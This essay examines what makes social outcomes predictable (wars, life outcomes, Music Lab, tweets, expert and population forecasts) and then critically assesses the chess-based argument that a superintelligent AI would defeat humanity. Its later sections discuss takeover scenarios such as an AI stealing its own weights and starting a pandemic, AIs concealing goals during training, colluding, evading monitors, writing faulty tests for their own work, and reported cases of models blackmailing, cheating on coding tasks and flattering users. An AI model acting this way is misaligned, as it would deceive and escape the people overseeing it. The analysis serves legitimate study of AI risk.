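Chess players both want checkmate, and the rules determine who has won, but the two sides in a war often want different things. Cianciara argues that strong sides tend to lose when they try to change the other side's political or social system, and to win when they want something more limited. In 1999 NATO wanted Yugoslav troops to leave Kosovo, and it achieved this without replacing the Yugoslav government. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies tried to build a new political system, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

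The United States fought Iraq twice with different aims. In 1991 it drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait within weeks. In 2003 it overthrew the Iraqi government just as quickly, but then spent years fighting insurgents while it tried to establish a new one. A forecaster who compared only the American and Iraqi armies would have expected the two wars to go similarly.

Only seven wars between 1990 and 2008 fit Cianciara's definition, but a broader study of military interventions by major powers found a similar pattern. *Patricia L. Sullivan*, the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of the political scientist, summarises her results. When force alone could achieve the aim, 75% of interventions succeeded, after an average of 15 months. When the aim required the other side to comply, fewer than half succeeded, and they lasted an average of 36 months.

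The weak side can often achieve its aim just by surviving, like a chess player who needs only a draw. A grandmaster with a winning position has no reason to stop playing, but the stronger government in a war may decide that victory isn't worth more fighting and withdraw. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that this is why big nations lose small wars. The weak side is fighting for its existence, while the strong side's survival isn't at stake, so its public or its elites eventually force it to pull out. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often care a great deal about distant wars, and that Mack's theory doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly.

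Other countries can also intervene in a war, whereas nobody can add pieces during a chess game. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and the United States later armed the Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. But the pattern Arreguín-Toft found held even without outside help. Weak sides that received none were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed.

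In the Vietnam War, the steps were easier to predict than the outcome, the reverse of the usual case. American forces won most of the large battles, so someone who picked them to win each one would usually have been right, but could still have been wrong about the war. By Arreguín-Toft's account, the United States had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969. But the war continued for four more years, American opinion turned against it, and the United States withdrew in 1973 without securing South Vietnam.

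These records also leave out conflicts in which the weak side gave in without a war. Denmark surrendered within hours when Germany invaded in 1940, since it had no hope of winning. Governments that are sure they will lose have good reason to give in, so the wars that are fought are more likely to have an uncertain result. Strong states therefore probably get their way in more than 71.5% of their disputes with weak ones.

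### How will a child's life turn out?

A person's life has no opponent, and most people try to steer it towards similar things, such as good health and a secure home. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a large public competition that researchers ran to find out how well anyone can predict how lives turn out.

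The data came from a study that has followed several thousand American children since their birth around 2000. They included 12,942 variables, and researchers had already used them in over 750 papers, according to van der Laken (2020) in *How 457 data scientists failed to predict life outcomes*. *Introduction to the Special Collection on the Fragile Families Challenge*, by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, lists the six outcomes that participants built models to predict: the child's school grades and perseverance at age 15, whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

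The 160 teams received information from birth to age nine for every family, but the age-15 results for only half of them. The organisers then scored the models on families whose results the teams had never seen, using *R²*, the share of the differences between families that a model explains. A model that predicts the average for every family scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be if we guessed the average for everyone. At 0.05, it is only 2.5% smaller.

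The organisers' simple benchmark did nearly as well. It used four facts: the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity at the child's birth, and the same outcome or a similar one measured when the child was nine. The choice of method made little difference, since different teams tended to make large errors about the same families.

The number of families in trouble can still be predictable. Suppose each of 1,000 similar families has a 6% chance of facing eviction. If their troubles are independent, there is a 95% chance that between about 45 and 75 families will face eviction, even if nobody can say which ones. A recession would make this forecast less reliable because it affects many families at once.

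### Would more data or newer models help?

Two kinds of error limit these predictions. A model may have been trained on too few families to learn how their circumstances affect their lives. This *learning error* shrinks with more examples. But two families may look identical in the data and still fare differently, perhaps because a parent in one falls ill or a teacher takes an interest in one child. No model can remove this *irreducible error* without new kinds of information, and even those can't include events that happen after the forecast.

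In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others published interviews with 40 families from the study. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Adding facts about each family can reduce the irreducible error, but it also gives the model more possible patterns to learn from the same number of families.

National records offer far more examples. Danish researchers trained a model called life2vec on records covering about six million people. In one test on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, the model correctly identified whether a person had died or survived about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

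The result is less useful for predicting individual deaths than it sounds. Suppose that 1.5% of people this age die within four years, and that the model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. Only about 5% of the people it predicts will die actually die, because survivors are much more common. That is still over three times the ordinary risk, which might interest a life insurer, but it isn't much use to a particular person.

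In 2025 Salganik and others described a way to turn Dutch government records into written life histories for language models to read. These histories could combine some of the detail of an interview with the size of a national register. They would still leave out anything nobody had recorded, which might include a teacher's encouragement.

### The same songs in eight worlds

We get only one history of each war and each childhood. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem in an experiment they published in 2006. They set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

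Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who didn't know what others had chosen. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well. A song among the top five in quality had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a world, compared with about 10% if quality had made no difference.

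Songs that were already popular attracted more downloads, much as drawing a red ball from Pólya's urn makes another red more likely. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of in a random grid, the most popular songs gained a larger share, and it became harder to predict which songs those would be. A forecaster could therefore be sure that a few songs would take a large share of the downloads without knowing which ones.

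### How far will a tweet travel?

Martin, Hofman and colleagues tested prediction on a far larger scale in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They tried to predict how many times people would share each of 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular websites. Fewer than 3% of the tweets reached ten shares.

Knowing the subject, the website and how well the same link had done before hardly helped, and R² stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the person who posted it, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had shared that person's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42. The best model, tested on tweets with more complete information, reached 0.48. The poster's past success, which is the kind of information a chess rating summarises, was the best single predictor and did almost as well alone.

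The remaining error could come from poor models or from luck. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading by chance through a network of seven million accounts. The forecaster knew the network and exactly how appealing each post was. When the posts had similar appeal, predictions could be much better than on the real Twitter. They got worse when appeal varied more or when the forecaster misjudged it even slightly. The researchers concluded that, in practice, predictions for Twitter probably could not get much better than their own.

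They also warn against confusing forecasts made beforehand with forecasts made once early results are in. It is much easier to predict a tweet's final reach after watching it spread for an hour, or a film's total earnings after its opening weekend, because early success tends to bring more success. But these later forecasts don't help anyone decide which film to make. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) similarly recommends finding out whether a social process is predictable, and which measurements are informative, before trying to predict it.

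A model that predicts single tweets poorly can still predict the average for groups of tweets accurately. In an earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues describe, R² was only about 0.34 for the sizes of individual tweets, but about 0.98 when predicted average sizes were compared with actual averages. An advertiser who pays for thousands of posts may therefore get roughly the total audience expected without knowing which posts will succeed.

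### Expert forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts in politics and economics. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as a country's government spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the average expert did little better than someone who gave each answer the same probability. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own field.

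The experts did better over short periods, but Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In the forecasting tournaments he helped run from 2011, the best volunteers were more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were when forecasting 100 days ahead.

Experts can forecast some events further ahead. Tetlock and others later checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting whose borders would change. One reason may be that a bomb takes years of preparation, while a state can break up in months, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

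### Why population is easier to predict

In the late 1950s the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion. The population had more than doubled in the meantime, so the projection was much better than a forecast of little change would have been.

Demographers can forecast a population because it changes slowly and they know people's ages. Everyone who will be 70 in 2046 is already about 50. To estimate how many 70-year-olds there will be, a demographer needs only today's number of 50-year-olds, their likely death rates and some allowance for migration. Errors for different countries also partly cancel out, so world forecasts are usually more accurate than forecasts for a single country.

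Births are harder to predict because many couples may change their plans for the same reason. In the 1930s many American demographers expected the population to stop growing within a few decades, and then the baby boom began. An error in predicted births affects the total population forecast slowly. Suppose births each year equal 1% of a country's population, and a forecaster overestimates them by 20% for ten years. The forecast will then be about 2% too high for the whole population but about 20% too high for children under ten. It would be much less useful to a school planner than to someone estimating the demand for food.

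### Peter Turchin's forecast for 2020

Revolutions and riots don't have such a steady basis. But in 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to history, warned in a letter to *Nature* that political instability in the United States and Western Europe was likely to peak around 2020. The United States had mass protests and riots that year, and a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021.

In Turchin's theory, political stress has three sources: ordinary people's living standards stagnate, too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions, and the state runs short of money and public trust. His measure of stress multiplies the three, so if each one doubles, stress rises eightfold. He doesn't claim to predict the event that sets off the unrest, and in that respect his forecast resembles the chess forecast.

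In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev compared the forecast with records of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply since 2010 in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries. They regarded this as a success, and it counts in the theory's favour that Turchin had published the date ten years earlier.

It is still weak evidence for his explanation. He had also noted that American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and anyone could extend that pattern to 2020 without measuring wages or elites. The pandemic, which the theory didn't predict, may have made the unrest worse. Protests also spread during the 2010s in many countries the forecast didn't cover, so they may have had a common cause such as social media.

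Suppose the theory gave serious unrest an 80% chance and a historian without the theory would have given it 40%. The successful forecast then doubles the odds that the theory is right. Someone who had given the theory a 10% chance of being right should now give it about 18%. A series of dated forecasts for different countries, including some that predicted calm, would provide much more evidence.

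### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about people can change the outcome by changing what they do. This is called *reflexivity*. Popper called it the "Oedipus effect", because the prophecy about Oedipus helped cause the events it foretold.

Suppose a radio station forecasts how many drivers will use a bridge, and some of them avoid it if they expect a queue. If the station announces a share p, the share who actually use the bridge is

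0.8 − 0.6p.

Without an announcement, 80% of drivers would use the bridge. If the station announces 80%, only 32% do, so the forecast is badly wrong because people believed it. But if it announces 50%, exactly 50% use the bridge. The station could find this figure by trial and error. If it begins with 80% and then announces the previous day's result each morning, the shares on the bridge on the first four days are 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and later shares keep getting closer to 50%.

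The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind always exists if people's response changes smoothly with the announcement. The result can't fall below a forecast of 0% or rise above a forecast of 100%, so some forecast in that range must come true. But to find it, the forecaster must know how people will react.

Sometimes more than one forecast could come true, depending on which one people believe. If everyone expects a bank to survive, they leave their money in it and it survives, but even a sound bank may fail if everyone expects it to and rushes to withdraw their money. A second Music Lab experiment found a similar effect when it reversed the songs' popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Many of them then became more popular, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

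In other cases, no definite public forecast can be right. If a general always does the opposite of what he hears forecast, predictions that he will attack from the north or from the south will both be wrong. A chess player can also avoid a move that someone has predicted aloud. But a beginner playing a grandmaster can do little about a forecast that the grandmaster will win, so that forecast remains reliable even when public. Reflexivity matters most when the people who hear a forecast have both a reason and the power to change the outcome.

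Even population forecasts can change the outcome they predict. Projections of rapid growth helped persuade China's leaders to introduce the one-child policy in 1980. Those projections described what would happen if people and governments didn't respond to them, so if births then fall below the projection, that doesn't show that the forecaster misunderstood how populations grow.

### Averages, contests and neither

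Social outcomes behave like averages when many people contribute to them and no single event affects everyone, as with population or the number of evictions in an ordinary year. American road deaths did not behave this way during the pandemic. About 36,000 people died on the roads in 2019. If each death were an independent accident, the number should have changed by only a few hundred from year to year, but it rose to about 43,000 in 2021. Drivers had changed their behaviour, so thousands of separate accidents had causes in common.

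A war is like a chess contest when the strong side has a limited aim that force can achieve and is willing to keep fighting until it does, because the forecaster then has a fair idea of that side's goal, ability and setting. A long occupation is different, because the strong side may change its aim, run out of patience or face new opponents, and it can win nearly every battle without getting closer to an end.

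Hit songs, individual lives and revolutions fit neither description well. People try to steer all three, but nobody has enough control to make the result reliable, and one early success or accident can influence everything that follows. Forecasters can still give useful probabilities, especially if they update them as events unfold. They can also predict some broader results, for example that a few songs will dominate the charts, but a band can't use that prediction to work out whether its own song will be one of them.

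## Does the chess argument show how a contest with a superintelligent AI would end?

The chess example is now best known as part of an argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define a superintelligence as a machine that is better than every human at almost every mental task. They expect someone to build one eventually unless governments prevent it, but they don't claim to know when or how it will be built, or which steps it would take to defeat us.

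*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides questions about the future into hard calls and easy calls. According to Adler's review, which has the same title as the book, small variations that nobody can foresee can change the answer to a hard call, while an easy call is about where a system ends up whatever path it takes. The examples of easy calls are an ice cube melting in a cup of water and a person losing to Stockfish at chess.

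*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the book's online supplement, makes the argument with chess. Yudkowsky and Soares can't predict Stockfish 17's moves, since they would have to play at least as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. Similarly, they think that as AIs that steer the real world get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that "they’ll reach whatever destination they were steering toward".

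On its own, this implies only that a superintelligence will get what it wants. To conclude that people will lose, one also needs four premises:

- The AI and humanity are in a contest.
- The AI pursues a goal.
- Its advantage is large in the activities that decide the contest.
- Its success excludes ours.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained in an online discussion that the Stockfish comparison leaves such assumptions unstated. He asked why we should expect a zero-sum game, why all the humans would be on one side and all the AIs on the other, whether the AI would want to win, and what winning would mean. He accepted that chemists can predict where a reaction will settle without following each step, because they have strong evidence that it will settle, but he had seen no comparable reason to expect advanced AI to lead to one particular outcome regardless of how people develop it.

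### Who is playing whom?

Chess is *zero-sum*, which means that one player can gain only what the other loses. Most dealings between people are different. A buyer and a seller can both gain from a trade, even if one negotiates much better, so predicting that the stronger party will do well doesn't imply that the weaker one will do badly. But Yudkowsky and Soares infer a conflict from the goals they expect the AI to have, rather than simply assuming one.

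The contest may also have more than two sides. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus thinks people could prevent widespread collusion without controlling every agent perfectly.

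The number of sides matters even if people are by far the weakest. Suppose ten equally capable AIs with different goals compete for control, and two of them have goals that would leave people safe. A spectator could be nearly sure that one of the AIs would win, but people would still have a 20% chance of surviving.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people facing a superintelligent AI would have other AIs to help them. They distinguish AIs that pursue their own long-term plans from AIs that do short tasks whose results people can check, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. They say the relevant contest is between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AIs. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

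Chess gives this idea mixed support. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine regularly beat engines playing alone. But Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Still, a beginner who copied Stockfish's moves would nearly always draw against Stockfish. The beginner needs no skill as long as the engine advising them is as strong as the opponent and is trying to help.

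### What would the AI want?

The rules of chess define the goal, and Stockfish's programmers built it to pursue that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have goals in the same sense that Stockfish wants to win, because it would do whatever led to them. They also argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks trains it to want things. Kraus notes that companies are trying to build AIs that pursue goals more independently, because such systems could be profitable.

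But Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is nearly impossible to predict what those goals will be. Instead of writing the goals down, engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the AI performs well, and nobody can read the goals from those numbers. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced but left their descendants with a craving for ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something its makers never intended.

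This is a serious difference from chess. If we know only that an AI is very capable, we can't predict what the world will look like once it has succeeded, just as we can't predict whether White will win if we know Kasparov's strength but not which color he is playing.

Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap by claiming that an AI can usually achieve more of whatever it wants if it has more energy, materials and computing power, and that it can achieve little if someone switches it off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this idea earlier, and researchers call it *instrumental convergence*. Chess players rely on a small version of it. Even if they can't guess an opponent's plan, they expect the opponent to protect the queen, because a queen is useful in almost any plan.

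If the claim is right, a forecaster doesn't need to know the AI's goal, because a vast number of goals lead to the same outcome. In the book's fictional scenario, the AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. It could do this without hating people, as long as it had a use for the planet and no reason to keep them alive.

The claim is most convincing for an AI that wants as much as possible of something. An AI that wants only to finish a bridge design has little use for the whole planet. Barak and Edelman think that training on short tasks tends to produce AIs with such limited goals. They imagine an AI programmer that learns to pass tests and later writes the tests for its own work. It could write a faulty test, accept one failure and then pass every later test easily. They expect it not to, because training rewarded it for each task separately and never for its total over many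 tasks.

Barak and Edelman's real example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word. GPT-3 doesn't write "blah" over and over, even though after a few bad guesses each new word would be very easy to predict and its total score would be excellent. They conclude that a long-term goal would reliably emerge from short-term training only if pursuing that goal also helped with the short-term task.

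A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* described how a long-term goal could help an AI perform well. If an AI happens to acquire such a goal during training, it has a reason to do well, since otherwise training might change the goal. AIs with very different long-term goals would all behave well in training, and engineers couldn't tell them apart by their results. This explains how a dangerous goal could survive, but not how likely one is to arise. Barak and Edelman's argument is also less reassuring as companies train AIs for longer projects.

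Counting possible goals doesn't show how the contest would end either, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Even if 99% of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to take everything, a trained AI wouldn't necessarily have a 99% chance of having one of them. Similarly, nearly all the text in a library makes sense, even though nearly all possible strings of letters are nonsense, because writers don't choose letters at random.

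Kraus objects to the comparison with evolution on similar grounds. No engineer watched over evolution, paused it to run tests, or changed it when something went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can safely test only AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, and that the results may not hold for stronger ones, just as a spacecraft that passes its tests on Earth may still fail near Mars. Kraus doubts that the weaker and stronger AIs will differ so sharply.

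### Could people survive the AI's success?

Barnett's question about what winning means is harder to answer for an AI than for a chess player. Winning might mean that the AI ends up with more resources than people have, which people could live with, or that it kills everyone.

An AI that had spread into space might lose very little by sparing people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest could easily leave us ours. Yudkowsky has replied that the AI would still need a reason to accept even a small loss. A billionaire could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but normally doesn't. The AI would also give up more by sparing us at first, while the Earth was the only place where it could build anything.

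The reply seems right but incomplete. The AI would need some reason to spare us, such as a little concern for people or something to gain from a bargain, but it wouldn't need to share all our values. Whether we could survive if it succeeded therefore depends on details of its goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider nearly impossible to predict.

### How much would it gain from planning ahead?

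We know from thousands of games how large Stockfish's advantage is. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives its rating as 3700, over 800 points above the highest that any human has reached. There is no such rating for steering the real world. Knowing only that an AI would be better at it than people isn't enough to predict how a contest would end, since a chess player with a 100-point rating advantage can still expect to give up more than a third of the game points.

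Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap between humanity and a superintelligent AI to be huge, like the one between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army. They point out that computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, that an AI could copy itself within minutes, and that it might invent technologies nobody has thought of.

Barak and Edelman expect the gap to shrink as plans get longer. Many people and organisations influence events over several years, and small surprises can change what each of them does. Past some point, even the best forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence stops helping. They therefore expect AI to be more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive.

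They support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

This is weak evidence about machines. Companies and voters also choose leaders for charm, ambition and connections. The scores also cover only differences between humans, and none of the Swedish executives could think a thousand times faster than their rivals or attend every company meeting at once.

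Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits some abilities, however intelligent the agent is. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict, because the brain may magnify tiny disturbances. This would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely over a long period. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of story this undermines. In the story, an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the listener's next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could understand and that ends as the AI intended.

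A takeover needn't depend on such a chain. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* wrote that a capable AI would make plans that don't require predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that chaos would protect us only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. That is hard to believe, since we expect human science and technology to keep advancing.

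An AI could also correct its course as it went. Suppose its plan has 20 stages, and each attempt at a stage has a 90% chance of success. After a failure, the AI can try the stage again unless the failure ended the whole plan, for example because someone noticed and shut the AI down.

| Share of failures that end the plan | Chance of completing all 20 stages |
|---|---|
| All | 12% |
| Half | 34% |
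| One in ten | 80% |
| None | 100% |

The first and last rows differ in how often the AI can recover from a failure, not in how well it predicts the result of an attempt. Kraus suggests using cheap language models to watch other AIs' memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. If such monitoring raised the share of failures that end the plan from one in ten to half, the AI's chance of success would fall from 80% to 34%. Nobody would need to know in advance which stage would fail. A superintelligence would expect the monitoring, however, and try to avoid it.

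### What can games tell us about the size of the gap?

An AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, so a person can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to find the draw. Such positions are rare, and Stockfish still beats every human.

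*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses AlphaZero to argue that even superhuman players have familiar limits. AlphaZero taught itself chess, but it rediscovered openings people had played for centuries, and most of its moves made sense to experts. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. According to the essay, a superintelligence would face the same physical constraints as we do, including the need for energy. The essay also predicts that a grandmaster would crush AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen, although later engines trained for odds games have done much better at that handicap than this prediction implies.

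A commenter replied that comparing several games changes the lesson. Perfect play in noughts and crosses gets only a draw against a careful child. Chess leaves far more room for superior play, and Go leaves more still, so the real world might leave even more.

Games favor machines partly because the rules are known and a program can play millions of practice games. Barak and Edelman point out that nobody can return the real world to an earlier position and try a different move. Tests of AI on open-ended tasks are therefore better evidence than results from another board game.

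### Persuading people

An AI that wanted power might need people's help, so persuasion is one of the skills that matter. Barak and Edelman were sceptical about it, comparing the task to talking a dog out of a bone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models against people in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a person who argued for it.

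Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AIs moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, they were still less persuasive than the AIs. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each human was, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AIs' average.

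The AIs' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write, and how quickly. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's emphasis on machine speed better than it fits stories about an AI that finds a single irresistible sentence.

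The AIs were more persuasive than the humans, but they were far from certain to persuade any particular person. Of those who opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AIs' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, an AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

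The participants had agreed to take part and typically talked for about 14 minutes, which few people would do with an unwanted caller. These AIs also weren't superintelligent, so the experiments can't show how persuasive a later one might be.

### Forecasting events

Forecasting tournaments test Barak and Edelman's argument more directly, since a long plan depends on judging what will happen. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its best AI forecasters with a team of professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team was 20.03 points behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from a tie, although professionals still took the top four individual places.

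In September 2026 an AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Its developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AIs had probably matched skilled humans on another test, ForecastBench. De Neufville, who reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), works with an AI forecasting company. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had objected that the test doesn't compare the two directly, because the humans answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AIs answered different ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it also has an interest in the result.

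This progress is very fast, but a tie is far short of Stockfish's lead. AIs may be passing through the human level on their way to a much higher one, or the best humans may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The next few years of tournaments should help decide between these explanations. If AIs pull well ahead, Barak and Edelman's ceiling must be higher than human performance suggests, at least over a few months. The cup covers only about four months, and good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

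A planner also has to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement and thought the AIs of late 2026 were still behind the best humans.

### The conditional forecast

If an AI persistently pursues a goal that people can't survive, and its real-world advantage over people and their tools is as large as Stockfish's is in chess, the chess argument supports expecting the AI to win, even though we can't say how.

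In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus raises the common objection that better security at AI companies and laboratories would make these steps harder. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a much stronger player who finds one path blocked will take another. That answer holds if only one path is blocked, but improving security everywhere would be more like removing the stronger player's queen, and the size of the advantage would again be in question.

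Chess can't show that the conditions hold, so researchers have to study how training shapes an AI's goals and measure its abilities against those of people with good tools. They also can't count past results, as chess players do, because no superintelligence has ever existed.

Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once gave a *New York Times* columnist a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that figure rested only on the four premises, each would need a probability of about 99.9%, given the ones before it. If each had a probability of 90% instead, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. Yudkowsky has warned against multiplying probabilities like this, because people tend to set each one too low and to forget other ways the same outcome could happen. An AI could, for instance, cause a catastrophe by mistake. Someone who gave each premise 90% could therefore arrive at a total above 66%,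 but to reach 99.5% they would need strong evidence either for those other routes or for the premises themselves.

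## How can a forecast of the end be tested before the end comes?

Any test of a forecast of human extinction has to rely on earlier events, since nobody would be left to see the forecast come true. But Yudkowsky holds that extinction is easier to predict than the events leading up to it, and his critics suspect that this belief makes his forecast untestable.

### The charge

In 2024, responding to a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plans, Matthew Barnett complained that its researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so their theory seems *unfalsifiable*, meaning no observation could count against it. He put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at the institute put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. In his view, anyone that confident about the end should be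 able to predict something earlier that other people don't expect. He called the claim that endpoints are easier to predict a "cop-out", because it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, repeated the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. They think a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals should make testable predictions about today's AIs too, and that without any it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for evidence from a superintelligence.

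In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users, and argue that this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so this behaviour fits a theory of human-like drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AIs every day without catching them in a plot to kill everyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

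S.K.'s point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, mentions behaviour that is harder to call human, such as some chatbots' obsession with spirals. S.K. also points out that no known model could take over or survive without people. An AI with hostile goals would therefore have had nothing to gain from attacking, so good behaviour so far is weak evidence that an AI is friendly.

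That seems right, but it limits what either side can conclude. If an AI would behave well whether or not it was dangerous, its good behaviour can't reassure us much, and its occasional bad behaviour supports the alien-drives theory only if other theories made it less likely. People easily give credit for a prediction that wasn't new, as one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* shows. A 1998 paper described a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. So AI researchers knew that programs exploit badly designed rewards before Yudkowsky began writing about the dangers of AI, and he deserves little credit for expecting it.

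### Is it a cop-out?

Barnett's general rule has exceptions, such as the decay of an atom and the climate of 2100, but he wants a reason to think AI is one of them.

Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* defends such forecasts with a story about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme's spokesman points out that everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144% of what they had put in. A critic replies that these payouts would be just as likely whether the manager was investing wisely or using new deposits to attract more. The critic expects a collapse but can't say whether it will come within two years. The spokesman calls this forecast unfalsifiable and is proud that his own prediction, another 144%, could turn out wrong.

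Yudkowsky answers that being easy to refute doesn't make a claim more likely. If the scheme has a 50% chance of collapsing within two years, calling that chance zero isn't more scientific. Similarly, a single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, yet most coins are fair.

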